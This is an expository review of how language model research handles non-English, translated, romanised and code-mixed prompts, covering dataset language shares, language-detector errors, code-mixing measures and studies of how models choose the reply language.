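# Non-English and mixed-language prompts versus translated test items in language model research

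## The kinds of non-English test item and the dominance of English

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model trained further to answer messages. People write to chatbots in many languages and sometimes mix them. Researchers who study how models behave send them prompts (the messages a model answers) and examine the replies to learn, for instance, whether a model refuses dangerous requests, how it scores on a personality questionnaire, or which values its advice reflects. Most of these prompts are written in English or translated from it. The origin of the non-English prompts partly determines how well the results apply to someone who types in Hindi, or in Hindi mixed with English.

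An invented example will help to keep the terms apart. A researcher asks whether a chatbot advises people differently in English, in Hindi and in mixed Hindi–English when their parents oppose a job abroad. The researcher writes a *vignette*, a short scenario that researchers give a model in order to observe its judgment or advice. In the mixed version, the person seeking advice writes:

> Maine unko bola ki I got the offer but woh khush nahi hain

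The message means "I told them I got the offer but they are not happy." It is an example of *code-switching*, the use of two or more languages in one exchange, either between messages or within one. Someone who asks a question in Hindi and follows it up in English also code-switches. Switching inside a single message, as here, is *within-message mixing* (some papers call it code-mixing). The Hindi words are also *romanised text*, which is text written in Latin letters in a language that has another standard script, in this case Devanagari. Mixing and romanising are separate habits, since a person can type pure Hindi in Latin letters. A researcher who compares Devanagari Hindi with the message above has changed both the language and the script, and so cannot tell which of them affected the advice.

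### Laboratory studies and deployment traffic

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tests whether safety training makes a model less helpful in some languages than in others. The researchers used three English collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the sort that provokes *over-refusal* (declining a harmless request). GPT-4o translated the prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. With 100 prompts per collection in each of the six languages, including English, there were 1,800 test cases. Each prompt went to a safety-trained model and to a copy of it without its refusal mechanism. A *judge model*, a language model that scores or labels another model's replies, then picked the more helpful answer. Both versions should have the same weaknesses in written Thai, for example, so a preference for the copy points to the safety training.

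The alternative is to study *deployment traffic*, all the messages that a deployed model receives. A message that a real user sent is a *logged prompt*. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published such a study in July 2026, *Claude's values across models and languages*. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, drawn equally from 20 languages and three Claude models, or roughly 5,000 for each pairing. Claude itself labelled every conversation for the presence or absence of 339 values, such as warmth or accuracy. The prompts were not held constant, and people who write in Arabic may ask about different things from people who write in English, so the study adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. This adjustment depends on the accuracy of the labels, and two conversations with the same label can still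 differ in what was at stake.

In a laboratory test of the job-abroad question, the researcher sends the same dilemma in three forms, so differences in the advice are unlikely to come from differences in the dilemma, but no real user sent it. In deployment traffic, real users describe their own parents and job offers. However, those who write in Hindi may differ in age, income or country from those who write in English, and good advice should take those differences into account.

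Access also affects the choice, because the companies hold their users' conversations. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot in which researchers from a few outside groups write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. The groups include a laboratory at the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Public collections of conversations also exist, but they are mostly in English. In *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), 76.3% of a sample of 600 conversations from one such collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, were in English.

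### Where a test item comes from

A *translated item* is a test prompt that a program or a person has translated from its original language, usually English. The researcher in the example could make a machine-translated item by pasting the English vignette into a translation program, or a human-translated item by paying a translator to translate it without altering the story. Both methods can leave *translationese*, wording that shows a text was translated. For example, a program might well translate "job offer" as *naukri ka prastav*, which is correct but rather stiff Hindi, where many speakers would just say "offer".

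A *localised item* is a translated item that speakers have reworded and adapted to local names, institutions and ways of asking. In a localised version of the Hindi vignette, the parents might worry about what the relatives will say. The depth of adaptation varies widely. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a method of scoring. They describe one dataset, CultureGuard, in which "cultural adaptation" meant changes such as replacing American social security numbers with Aadhaar, the Indian identity number, while the underlying categories of harm stayed Western.

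A *natively authored item* is one that a fluent speaker wrote directly in the target language. BengaliMoralBench, another of the benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, has 3,000 items that 30 Bengali speakers wrote by hand. Some concern etiquette during load-shedding (planned power cuts), and others depend on the difference between voluntary charity and zakat, the alms that Islam requires. Translating an English ethics test probably would not have produced such items. A natively authored set can still be unrepresentative. AraSafe has 12,000 prompts from 110 native Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

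Logged prompts are the least tidy of all. If the invented message had come from a real log, it would be hard to use alone, because it contains no question and does not identify "them". Earlier messages in the conversation would have settled both points. Without them, a researcher would have to write the missing context, and the result would be partly the researcher's own work. Safety researchers seldom face this problem because they seldom use logged prompts. In *SafetyPrompts*, a review of 144 open datasets for testing or improving model safety, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) found very few with natural exchanges between users and models. About half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them.

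Some prompts fit none of these descriptions because a model wrote them. Researchers usually call these prompts synthetic. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) had models generate harmful requests directly in each of 12 European languages. They had first used DeepL, a translation program, to translate the instructions and starting examples from Polish into the other languages. The requests themselves were neither translated from English nor written by speakers of those languages.

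Benchmarks often combine items of different origins. Of the 37 works that Mustafa and Wu examined, published between 2019 and 2026, 8 were entirely natively authored, 2 were entirely translated, 2 were fully synthetic, and the other 25 were mixtures. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. LinguaSafe has translated, adapted and natively written prompts in 12 languages, while PolyGuardPrompts combines logged conversations with machine translations that humans have checked. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about who wrote the items from the label "multilingual benchmark". The origin can also be hard to establish from the published description. When the two reviewers separately rated how native the data were in 12 of the benchmarks, their agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they tightened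 their definitions afterwards. Readers don't have to guess when a study records the origin of every item.

The term *low-resource language* describes the language rather than the test item, and means a language with little text available for training models. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although it has about 230 million native speakers. Mustafa and Wu distinguish this shortage of data from a shortage of tests made for the language, and from a shortage of institutions and trained people to make them. The distinction matters because a language may have a fair amount of training text but no safety test of its own.

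### How much of the research is in English

The best-known count, by Röttger and colleagues, covers 144 safety datasets published between June 2018 and 17 December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were in English only and ten were in Chinese only. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one single-language dataset each. The remaining 16 covered English and at least one other language, so 129 datasets included English. One dataset covered 106 languages through automatic translation from English, while the other 143 together covered 31.

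The figure may slightly overstate the dominance of English. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some datasets. They gathered candidates by asking for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit and by following references from one publication to the next, which makes work that circulates mainly among Chinese or Korean researchers easier to miss.

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) annotated nearly 300 safety papers published from 2020 to 2024 in the conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language technology research. They set aside 28% as off-topic. The percentages in the table are calculated from their yearly counts.

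| Year | English-only papers | All other papers | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |
| Total | 169 | 49 | 78% |

The gap between the columns grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the share of English-only papers has hardly changed since 2023, and there are too few papers from earlier years to show a trend. Research on other languages has grown about as fast as research on English, from a much lower start. Even Chinese, which is not a neglected language in computing, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never name the language they studied, so readers have to infer it from the examples.

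The close match between the two percentages is weaker confirmation than it seems, because many datasets come with a paper and both counts probably include some of the same work. Neither count extends past 2024, but nothing in the later reviews suggests that English is no longer dominant. Mixed-language items are even scarcer. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's collection, 18 make no allowance for dialect or code-switching.

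Outside safety research, English and translation are less often the default. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,024 papers with benchmarks from 2021 to 2024, excluding English-only benchmarks. English was still the most frequent language because many benchmarks include it alongside others. But 61.4% of the benchmarks involved no translation. Human translators accounted for 13.2%, Google Translate for 8.8% and OpenAI's GPT models for 5.0%.

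That seems inconsistent with Mustafa and Wu, who name translation from English as the dominant method in their collection. They count only 2 of 37 works as translated throughout, so their claim has to rest on the partly translated works. Some of these do rely heavily on translation. In PolyGuard, a training set for safety filters, 77% of the 1.91 million examples are machine translations. The kind of task probably explains much of the remaining difference. The most common task in Wu and colleagues' collection is sorting texts into categories, and the texts often come from news sites and social media, where every widely spoken language has plenty to collect. Requests for dangerous help, or for advice about one's parents, are mostly in private logs.

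The evidence is weaker for psychometric tests, which are questionnaires and tasks that measure traits such as personality or values. Researchers now give these tests to models. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of this field, that most such evaluations focus on English. Their claim is the judgment of people who know the literature well, not a count of studies by language and year.

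Exceptions are easy to find. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) machine-translated English scales into seven other languages and had two people check samples. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven instruments in Chinese and English. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reversed the usual order by running all its experiments in Russian and leaving an English replication for later.

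There is also a reasonable argument for testing only in English. In a 2025 *EMNLP* study of models in the role of teachers, the researchers kept the personality and safety tests in English because, they argued, psychometric instruments need rigorous cross-cultural validation first. They had no way to check *measurement invariance*, which holds when a test measures the same thing in the same way in each language. Without it, a lower score in Hindi might reflect either the model or just the Hindi questionnaire. As a result, the study's findings apply only to English.

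### Why researchers translate

Cost is the obvious reason for relying on machine translation from English. AfriHate, a natively sourced hate-speech collection in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions and outside funding, according to Mustafa and Wu. Professionals were paid between 19 and 54 dollars an hour to adapt the prompts for RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages. Once an English set exists, a program can translate it into Thai or Korean for very little, and the cost per language does not rise as more are added.

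The better reason for using translated items is scientific. If every Hindi item has an English counterpart, a difference between the replies is unlikely to come from a difference in the questions. If Hindi speakers write their own vignettes about jobs abroad, the parents may object for other reasons, and the country and the amount of money at stake may differ. The chatbot's advice should then change too, so the researcher learns little about the effect of language. *AIPsychoBench* uses similar reasoning for questionnaires: people who are fluent in several languages typically get consistent results on the same scale in each, so if a model's scores shift with the language, the shift needs explaining.

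Translation achieves this constancy only approximately. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), an English–Chinese comparison, uses translated datasets with quality checks to keep the meanings aligned, but notes that subtle differences may remain. A translator can also preserve every fact and still change the situation. "My parents are against it" may suggest a disagreement to one reader and something close to a veto to another. A localiser who rewrites the line to reduce this difference gives up the word-for-word match that made translation attractive.

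Which loss matters more depends on the research question. A researcher who asks whether the chatbot treats the same dilemma differently in Hindi needs matched items, and careful translation is a sensible way to get them. If the aim is to learn what advice Hindi speakers receive, translated vignettes are a weak substitute for prompts that Hindi speakers wrote. Many of those prompts may resemble the mixed message more than they resemble a translation.

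## Finding out which languages users write in

Non-English and mixed-language prompts are more common in some populations than in others, so a study has to name its population before it can choose a mix of languages. The mix can change the main result even if the model stays the same. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of English prompts and 6% of prompts in other languages (both rates are invented). A test set that is 95% English will give a failure rate of 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 6% = 2.2%. If only half of users' messages to the model are in English, the rate in use is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 6% = 4%. The test result would be too low by almost half, even though the rates for English and for other languages were both measured correctly. With these numbers, every ten-point fall in the English share adds 0.4 points to the failure rate.

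### OpenAI's count of users

The company that runs a large chatbot has the most direct evidence of which languages its users write in. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (30 June 2026) reports that over half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share since July 2023.

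The figure depends on how OpenAI assigns each user one language. It chooses the most frequent language in the user's messages, even if that language accounts for less than half of them. Someone who writes 45% of their messages in English, 40% in Hindi and 15% in Marathi is therefore counted only as an English user. The figure covers adults who sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, and it uses each user's most recent language profile.

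A language's share of users can also be far from its share of messages. If six of ten users write in Spanish and send 5 messages a day each, while the other four write in English and send 20 each, Spanish accounts for 60% of users but only 30 of the 110 daily messages, or 27%. The failure rate in the opening example is per message, so it should be weighted by message shares. User shares are the right weights for counting people, such as those who use the model mainly in a language that nobody has tested.

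OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated page of usage statistics, covers only individual plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro). It excludes enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI warns that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented. The first release, drawn from 100,000 messages a month, broke down message counts by topic, age group and type of plan, but not by language.

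### Public logs

Researchers outside the companies mostly rely on public collections of conversations. To collect WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024, *WILDCHAT*) offered free access to ChatGPT on a public web page to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. They also calculated language shares for two other collections: LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where visitors try out and compare models, and ShareGPT, from a browser extension for publishing ChatGPT conversations. For ShareChat, the newest of the four, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025, *SHARECHAT*) used web archives to find 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through links. The last column of the table applies the invented failure rates of 2% and 6% to each collection.

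| Collection | Unit counted | English | Some other languages | Failure rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Turns | 52.9% | Chinese 13.4%, Russian 11.6%, Spanish 2.7% | 3.9% |
| ShareChat | Conversations | 61.8% | Japanese 18.0%, all others under 3% each | 3.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Turns | 78.0% | Russian 2.8%, Chinese 2.5%, Spanish 2.4% | 2.9% |
| ShareGPT | Turns | 92.4% | French 1.9%, Spanish 0.3%, Chinese 0.2% | 2.3% |

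A turn is one user message with its reply. The same model would look considerably safer on ShareGPT's mix than on WildChat's.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each collection recruited its users. The clearest case is a fifth collection, *compar:IA* (2026), from a site where the French government invites people to compare chatbots. Its prompts are 89% French and 9% English. WildChat required no account or payment. About 16% of its conversations came from Russian internet addresses and 10% from Chinese ones, although ChatGPT was not directly available in mainland China. The free page may well have attracted people who could not easily use the official service. Spanish leads the non-English languages in OpenAI's count but makes up under 3% of WildChat, so a test set modelled on WildChat would have too much Chinese and Russian and too little Spanish to represent ChatGPT's users.

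A few heavy users can also distort a public log. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research showing that such users dominate WildChat compared with a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) found that over half of the 15,000 WildChat interactions labelled German open with the same request for ten keywords, which looks like the work of one person or script. Counting users rather than turns would include that source once, not thousands of times.

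The figures also come from different years. The WildChat figures cover its first million conversations, from April 2023 through April 2024. The collection has since grown to 4.8 million, according to *Search Arena* (2025). ShareChat runs to October 2025. OpenAI's figure is for mid-2026, and over the previous three years its user numbers grew fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia.

The choice between counting turns and counting conversations seems to matter less. LMSYS-Chat-1M is 78% English by turn, and the 600-conversation sample in *Whose Facts Count?* was 76% English. Nor can that choice explain the gap between two counts of ShareGPT. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (Deng, Zhao and Huang, 2023) counted conversations and found just over 70% English and about 6% Chinese, while Zhao and colleagues counted turns and found 0.2% Chinese. Conversations in Zhao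 and colleagues' copy average 3.5 turns, so even if every Chinese conversation had only one turn, 6% of conversations would make up about 1.7% of turns. The two teams used different copies of the data and different language-detection programs, and at least one of those differences must be responsible for the gap.

None of these logs is a good guide for a study of one country. Data donation, in which users hand over their own chat histories, works better. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. English was the most common language in the Indian, Nigerian and Pakistani histories, and Portuguese in the Brazilian ones. The participants came from Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks, and were largely proficient in English, so the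 share of English is probably higher than among all users in these countries. Still, these histories are a better guide than WildChat to what Indians type.

### Topics and message lengths

If people ask about different things in different languages, a gap between languages may be due to topic. Wu and colleagues had a model sort requests by type, using 10,000 in each of six languages from WildChat and from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. Writing tasks made up 30–45% of requests in every language, and mathematics 3–7%. Translation made up 5–6% in the non-English languages and was absent in English. Programming ranged from 6% in German to 17% in Russian.

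They conclude that users share broadly similar interests, which is a fair guide to what a test should cover, but the differences are large enough to distort comparisons between languages. Suppose that a model fails on 10% of programming requests and 2% of all others, whatever the language. Its failure rate would be 3.4% in Russian and 2.5% in German only because more of the Russian requests are about programming, but a careless reader would conclude that it handles Russian worse. The repeated keyword request may also have lowered the German figure, since thousands of copies of one prompt reduce the share of all other requests.

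In *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?*, Creo examined the topics of messages in 28 European languages from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Creo used a program to convert each opening message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then tested whether messages in the same language were closer together than messages in different languages. The score was about −0.12 on a scale where 1 means separate clusters and 0 means overlap, so a message's language was a weak indicator of its subject. However, this test can miss differences in how often speakers of each language ask about a subject. For example, programming questions in Russian and German could overlap completely even if Russian speakers asked them three times as often.

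Conversation length varied more, with users writing an average of 92 words per conversation in Spanish, 89 in English, 59 in Polish and 46 in Czech. Languages with more conversations in the logs tended to have longer ones (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Grammar explains part of the difference. Finnish, for example, often uses a word ending where English uses a separate word. But longer messages also usually give a model more context, so comparing long English prompts with short Czech ones may measure the effect of context.

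The same person can also use different languages for different topics. On Curaçao and Aruba, participants in *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) used more Papiamentu/o with a chatbot when discussing local culture than when discussing university, though English dominated both conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar pattern in the donated histories. In India, 88.6% of the conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of those in which they shared feelings or reflections. The typical gap was only 0.8 percentage points between conversations on the same topic, so most of the overall difference came from the topics people discussed.

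Some gaps remained after the comparison. In India, English accounted for 70.8% of expressive conversations about emotional struggles and self-worth, and 80.7% of the other conversations on that topic. The largest gap was in casual greetings in Nigeria, where English accounted for 50.6% of expressive conversations and 90.2% of the rest. Part of the Nigerian gap may be measurement error, because greetings are short and language identification programs do badly on short texts.

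### How language detectors work and fail

The shares in the table come from programs called language detectors, since a million conversations are too many to label by hand. A traditional detector counts how often short sequences of letters occur in sample text from each language. For instance, "ich" is frequent in German and "ção" in Portuguese. For a new message, the detector calculates how probable the message's sequences would be in each language and returns the language with the highest score. Newer detectors learn numerical representations of the sequences instead of counting them, but most still return one language per text.

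Language detectors work best on text like their training text, which is rarely chat, so a high published score is a poor reason to choose one for chat logs. WildChat and ShareChat both used lingua, which was trained on text from news websites, according to the documentation of *lingua py*. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight other detectors on several kinds of text. It used the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses texts in a language or wrongly assigns texts to it; 100 is perfect. ConLID, a recent detector, scored 94.1 on professionally translated sentences but 59.2 on tweets. LangID, a much simpler detector that covers fewer languages, had the highest score on the tweets, 77.4. In *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), speakers labeled web text in 109 languages, and again no detector did well on every kind of text.

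Language detectors can misidentify short messages because they contain so little text. Creo found that a detector labeled messages such as "Test" as Estonian, and dropped every conversation whose first message had fewer than five words. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed lines of fewer than ten characters because identifying their language was not a meaningful task. Such filters are sensible, but if people write more briefly in Czech than in English, a minimum length removes a larger proportion of the Czech text and raises the English share.

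Romanised text causes a different error. Hindi news is written in Devanagari, so a detector that learned Hindi from news hasn't learned to recognise romanised Hindi such as "Maine unko bola ki". Roy Chowdhury and Garimella knew that their detector often mislabels romanised Hindi and Urdu, so for India, Nigeria and Pakistan they distinguished only between English and non-English. This is a reasonable precaution because a Hindi message mistaken for a third language still counts as non-English, but it doesn't help when the detector labels the message English.

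Pasted text can outweigh the user's own words. If someone types one line of Hindi above a 300-word English email, the message is almost entirely English by letter count, although the person was writing in Hindi. The reverse error also occurs. In the web text that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues collected, volunteers had labelled the phrase "Post a Comment" as Indonesian, Vietnamese and Swahili, presumably because they had selected whole pages in those languages.

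Giving each message a single language label also hides mixing. Ojo and colleagues tested detectors on sentences containing two languages, taking each detector's two highest-scoring languages as its answer. On 7,440 Hindi–English sentences, every detector with reported results found both languages less than 1% of the time. The best result for any pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. The detectors found one of the two languages about half the time, with a strong bias towards dominant languages such as English, so many mixed messages are probably counted as English. For chats that mix languages, *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* (2025) abandoned standard detectors and used a language model to label each word.

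Counts of rare languages are especially suspect. If a log has 500,000 English messages and the detector mistakes one in a thousand for Estonian, it will report 500 Estonian messages even if there are none. Researchers can correct for all these errors by having fluent speakers read a random sample of the messages under each label. If a detector labels 60% of an Indian log as English, and readers find that 10% of those messages are romanised or mixed Hindi, the estimated English share falls to 54%.

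### Weighting a test set

A researcher who knows what share of messages is in each language can correct for a badly balanced test set without rewriting it. They calculate the failure rate in each language, multiply it by that language's share of the traffic, and add the results. In the opening example, this raises the overall failure rate from 2.2% to 4%.

The correction is only as accurate as the separate rates. If only 50 of 1,000 test prompts are not in English and 3 of those fail, the measured failure rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Even if the English rate is exactly 2%, the weighted total could then be anywhere from roughly 1.6% to 9%. With 500 non-English prompts and 30 failures, the range for the total narrows to about 3–5%. It is therefore better to test enough prompts in each language and then apply the weights than to copy the traffic's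 proportions into a small test set.

"Other languages" is also too coarse a group. If the 50 prompts are all in French and much of the traffic is in Arabic, the 6% is weak evidence of the rate in Arabic. Researchers should measure a separate rate for each language with a substantial share of traffic, and list any untested languages as untested instead of giving them the average. If the shares are uncertain, they can calculate the total for several plausible mixes, as in the last column of the table.

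Researchers don't always need to know what share of messages users write in each language. If a model fails at the same rate in every language, a mostly English test gives the right overall failure rate. A study that only compares a model's answers to the same dilemma in English and Hindi doesn't need traffic weights either. Researchers do need weights to estimate how often users meet a failure when failure rates differ by language, but the published shares in the table provide none for mixed-language messages.

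## Measuring how users mix languages with chatbots

Weighting mixed-language messages requires counting them, and two researchers can get very different counts from the same log if they define mixing differently. The term covers at least four habits. People switch languages between messages, mix languages within a message, or give instructions in one language about content in another, such as a Hindi request to shorten a pasted English email. Many people also write entirely in Hindi except for a single borrowed word, such as "offer".

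These habits make different demands on a model. After a switch between messages, the model only has to detect the change of language. The pasted email makes it unclear which language the reply should be in. A borrowed word may need no special handling.

### The code-mixing index

The usual measure of mixing is the code-mixing index, which Das and Gambäck introduced in 2014. A person or a program first tags each word with its language, leaving out numbers, emoji and anything else that belongs to no language in particular. The index is then

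100 × (1 − words in the most used language ÷ language-tagged words).

The invented message about the job abroad, "Maine unko bola ki I got the offer but woh khush nahi hain", has eight Hindi words and five English ones. Its index is 100 × (1 − 8/13) = 38.5. A message in one language scores 0, and one in two languages scores at most 50, when half its words come from each. The other examples in the table are also invented.

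| Habit | Example | Index of each message |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between messages | "Woh khush nahi hain" ("They are not happy"), then "What should I tell them?" | 0 and 0 |
| Mixing within a message | "Maine unko bola ki I got the offer but woh khush nahi hain" | 38.5 |
| Instruction and content in different languages | "Isko chhota karo" ("Shorten this") above a 300-word English email | 1.0 |
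| Single borrowed word | "Unhone offer ke baare mein poocha" ("They asked about the offer") | 16.7, or 0 if "offer" counts as Hindi |

A researcher who averaged the index over a log would therefore completely miss the switch between messages and almost completely miss the Hindi instruction. The borrowed word could score well above both, though it is probably the least interesting case for a test of model behaviour.

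The index also ignores word order. If the user had written all eight Hindi words and then all five English ones, the score would still be 38.5, although the language would change only once. The switch-point fraction, which does reflect word order, is the share of boundaries between neighbouring words at which the language changes. It is 2 of 12 (0.17) in the original message and 1 of 12 (0.08) in the rearranged one. *IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of 1.3 million mixed conversations in nine Indian languages, reports both measures. The average index in its native-script conversations is 37.81, close to the invented message's 38.5. But the conversations are synthetic, generated from news articles and blog posts, so they don't show how much users mix languages.

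Even counting words can be a problem in Chinese, which has no spaces between them. Zhao and colleagues give a WildChat prompt that asks in Chinese how to write a paper's introduction, with only the word "introduction" in English. Splitting the Chinese part into four words gives an index of 20, while counting its six characters gives 14.3. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both divide and tag the text in the same way.

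### The Curaçao and Aruba study

Most people on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba use four languages: Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole, called Papiamentu on Curaçao and Papiamento on Aruba. For *Beyond Bilingual*, published in November 2026, 42 university students each had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, first about their studies and careers and then about local food and traditions. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data. They told the students to write in any language and to switch as they normally would. Eighteen students talked to GPT-5.5 and 24 to Llama 4 Maverick.

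Ordinary language detectors tend to miss mixing, and some do not cover the Creole. The researchers therefore had a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, label each message and flag any that contained more than one language, then corrected the labels by hand.

Of the students' 479 messages, 13 (2.7%) mixed languages. Twelve combined English with another language. In the other, a student who hoped to become a teacher wrote in Papiamentu but used Dutch for "policy" and "education inspection". Dutch is the language of administration on the islands, so these may simply have been the words that came to mind.

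Switching between messages was much more common. Depending on the conversation and the model, between 28% and 67% of the students changed language at least once. One student told the bot in English that they liked mild fish, then answered its next question, about marinades, in Dutch. Few students switched often, although the researchers had predicted frequent switching. The median was between 0 and 1.5 switches per conversation.

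English dominated both conversations. The combined share of the Creole and Spanish rose from 14.9% of messages in the university conversation to 23.6% in the one about food, while Dutch and English fell from 78.1% to 67.4%. The researchers had predicted both changes. Neither was statistically significant across all 42 students after correction for multiple tests, and nearly all of the movement came from the students who talked to GPT:

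| Share of messages in the Creole or Spanish | University conversation | Food conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (18 students) | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (24 students) | 23.9% | 24.5% |

Students got whichever model was available in their session, not one assigned at random, and the two groups already wrote very differently in the first conversation. The difference between the rows is therefore not evidence that GPT encourages people to use local languages.

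A comparison group makes the effect of topic more believable. Twenty international students at an English-language medical school on Curaçao went through the same procedure, all with GPT. English fell significantly, from 99.0% of their messages about university to 87.1% of those about food, as some of them switched to Urdu, Punjabi or Spanish. However, every participant in both groups discussed university first, so by the second conversation they had had five minutes to find out that the bot would switch languages when they did. That could explain some of the change.

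The 2.7% figure calls for caution even though the study was preregistered. The hypotheses concerned switching, choice of language and comfort, while the count of mixed messages was an exploratory addition. The figure also depends on few people. The students wrote about 11 messages each, so one more student who mixed languages in every message would have nearly doubled the count. Of the 64 people who began the first conversation, only 42 finished the study.

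The bot probably discouraged mixing. It opened every conversation in English and was instructed to reply entirely in the language of the user's last message. It did not always do so, and at least one reply combined Papiamentu and Dutch, but a student who mixed languages would usually have received a reply in only one. The messages were also short, averaging 6 to 11 words, which left little room for a second language. The study is good evidence that multilingual people can switch languages between messages while hardly ever mixing them within a message, but it is weak evidence of how often people mix languages when they start a conversation for their own purposes.

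### Choosing the language of the reply

The researchers gave the bot a fixed rule because models often choose the wrong reply language when a prompt contains two. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 conversations that mixed Korean and English, taken from the 4.8-million-conversation version of WildChat. Users specified the reply language in only 45 of them (13%), and many of those were translation requests. Users who mix languages therefore usually leave the model to work out the reply language. The sample cannot show how common mixing is among Korean users, because it included only conversations that contained it.

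Users in these conversations repeatedly mixed languages within a sentence or gave instructions in one language about content in another. Oh and colleagues built test prompts for each pattern. For the mixed sentences, GPT-4o inserted Korean noun phrases into English questions and English noun phrases into Korean questions. An example is an English question about why people do warm-up sets before exercise, with "warm-up sets" and "exercise" in Korean. The expected reply was in the *matrix language*, the language that supplies the sentence's grammar, which is English in this example.

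For the prompts with separate instructions and content, the expected response language depended on the task. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English passage presumably wants the summary in Korean, while someone who asks in Korean for corrections to an English draft wants the draft back in English. Native speakers of Korean and English judged which language they would expect, and Oh and colleagues kept only the prompts on which at least two annotators agreed.

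The five models, all released before 2026, replied in the expected language for 60.9–85.8% of the mixed sentences and 57.9–68.0% of the prompts with separate instructions and content. They almost always used the right language when the prompt stated it, so their errors were not due to a lack of Korean or English.

Most of the errors occurred on English questions containing a few Korean words. GPT-5.1 replied to these in English only 24% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro only 22%. When Korean questions contained English words, the models replied in Korean in over 99% of cases. For the English questions, models were also more likely to reply in the language of the prompt's last word, whatever its role in the sentence. A researcher who writes mixed test items could therefore change the reply language by moving a borrowed noun to the end.

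A system prompt that explained the rule for mixed sentences raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the English questions from 22% to 97%. The same approach lowered the score of Qwen 2.5, an open model, from 75% to 26%, so it does not work for every model.

These error rates cannot be applied to WildChat, because real conversations contain earlier messages that may settle the reply language and the constructed prompts do not. But the mistakes would matter to users. For over 92% of the mixed sentences, the annotators said a reply in the wrong language would at least make them state the language in later prompts. In the worst cases, they would reject the reply and ask again. Users who have learned to correct the chatbot this way may find it easier to write in one language from the start.

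### Estimates from logs and deployed services

There appears to be no published estimate of how many messages to chatbots mix languages, based on a large log or a deployed service, though some papers say that mixing is common. Zhao and colleagues write that WildChat users "commonly alternate between multiple languages" and support this with two Chinese–English examples. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, refers to "a huge population of chatbot users" who write Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Both statements are plausible, but neither gives a figure that could be used as a weight.

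The closest available figures to production data concern script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) analysed WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers had sent to an Indian maternal health organisation. Romanised text made up 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones. In the sample of 3,153 messages that the researchers used for their tests, the share was 45% for Kannada and 39% for Marathi. They also report an overall share of 56%, which matches this sample. That figure is less useful than the shares within each language, because they drew the sample to ensure coverage of each language and the overall share partly reflects how many messages they took from each.

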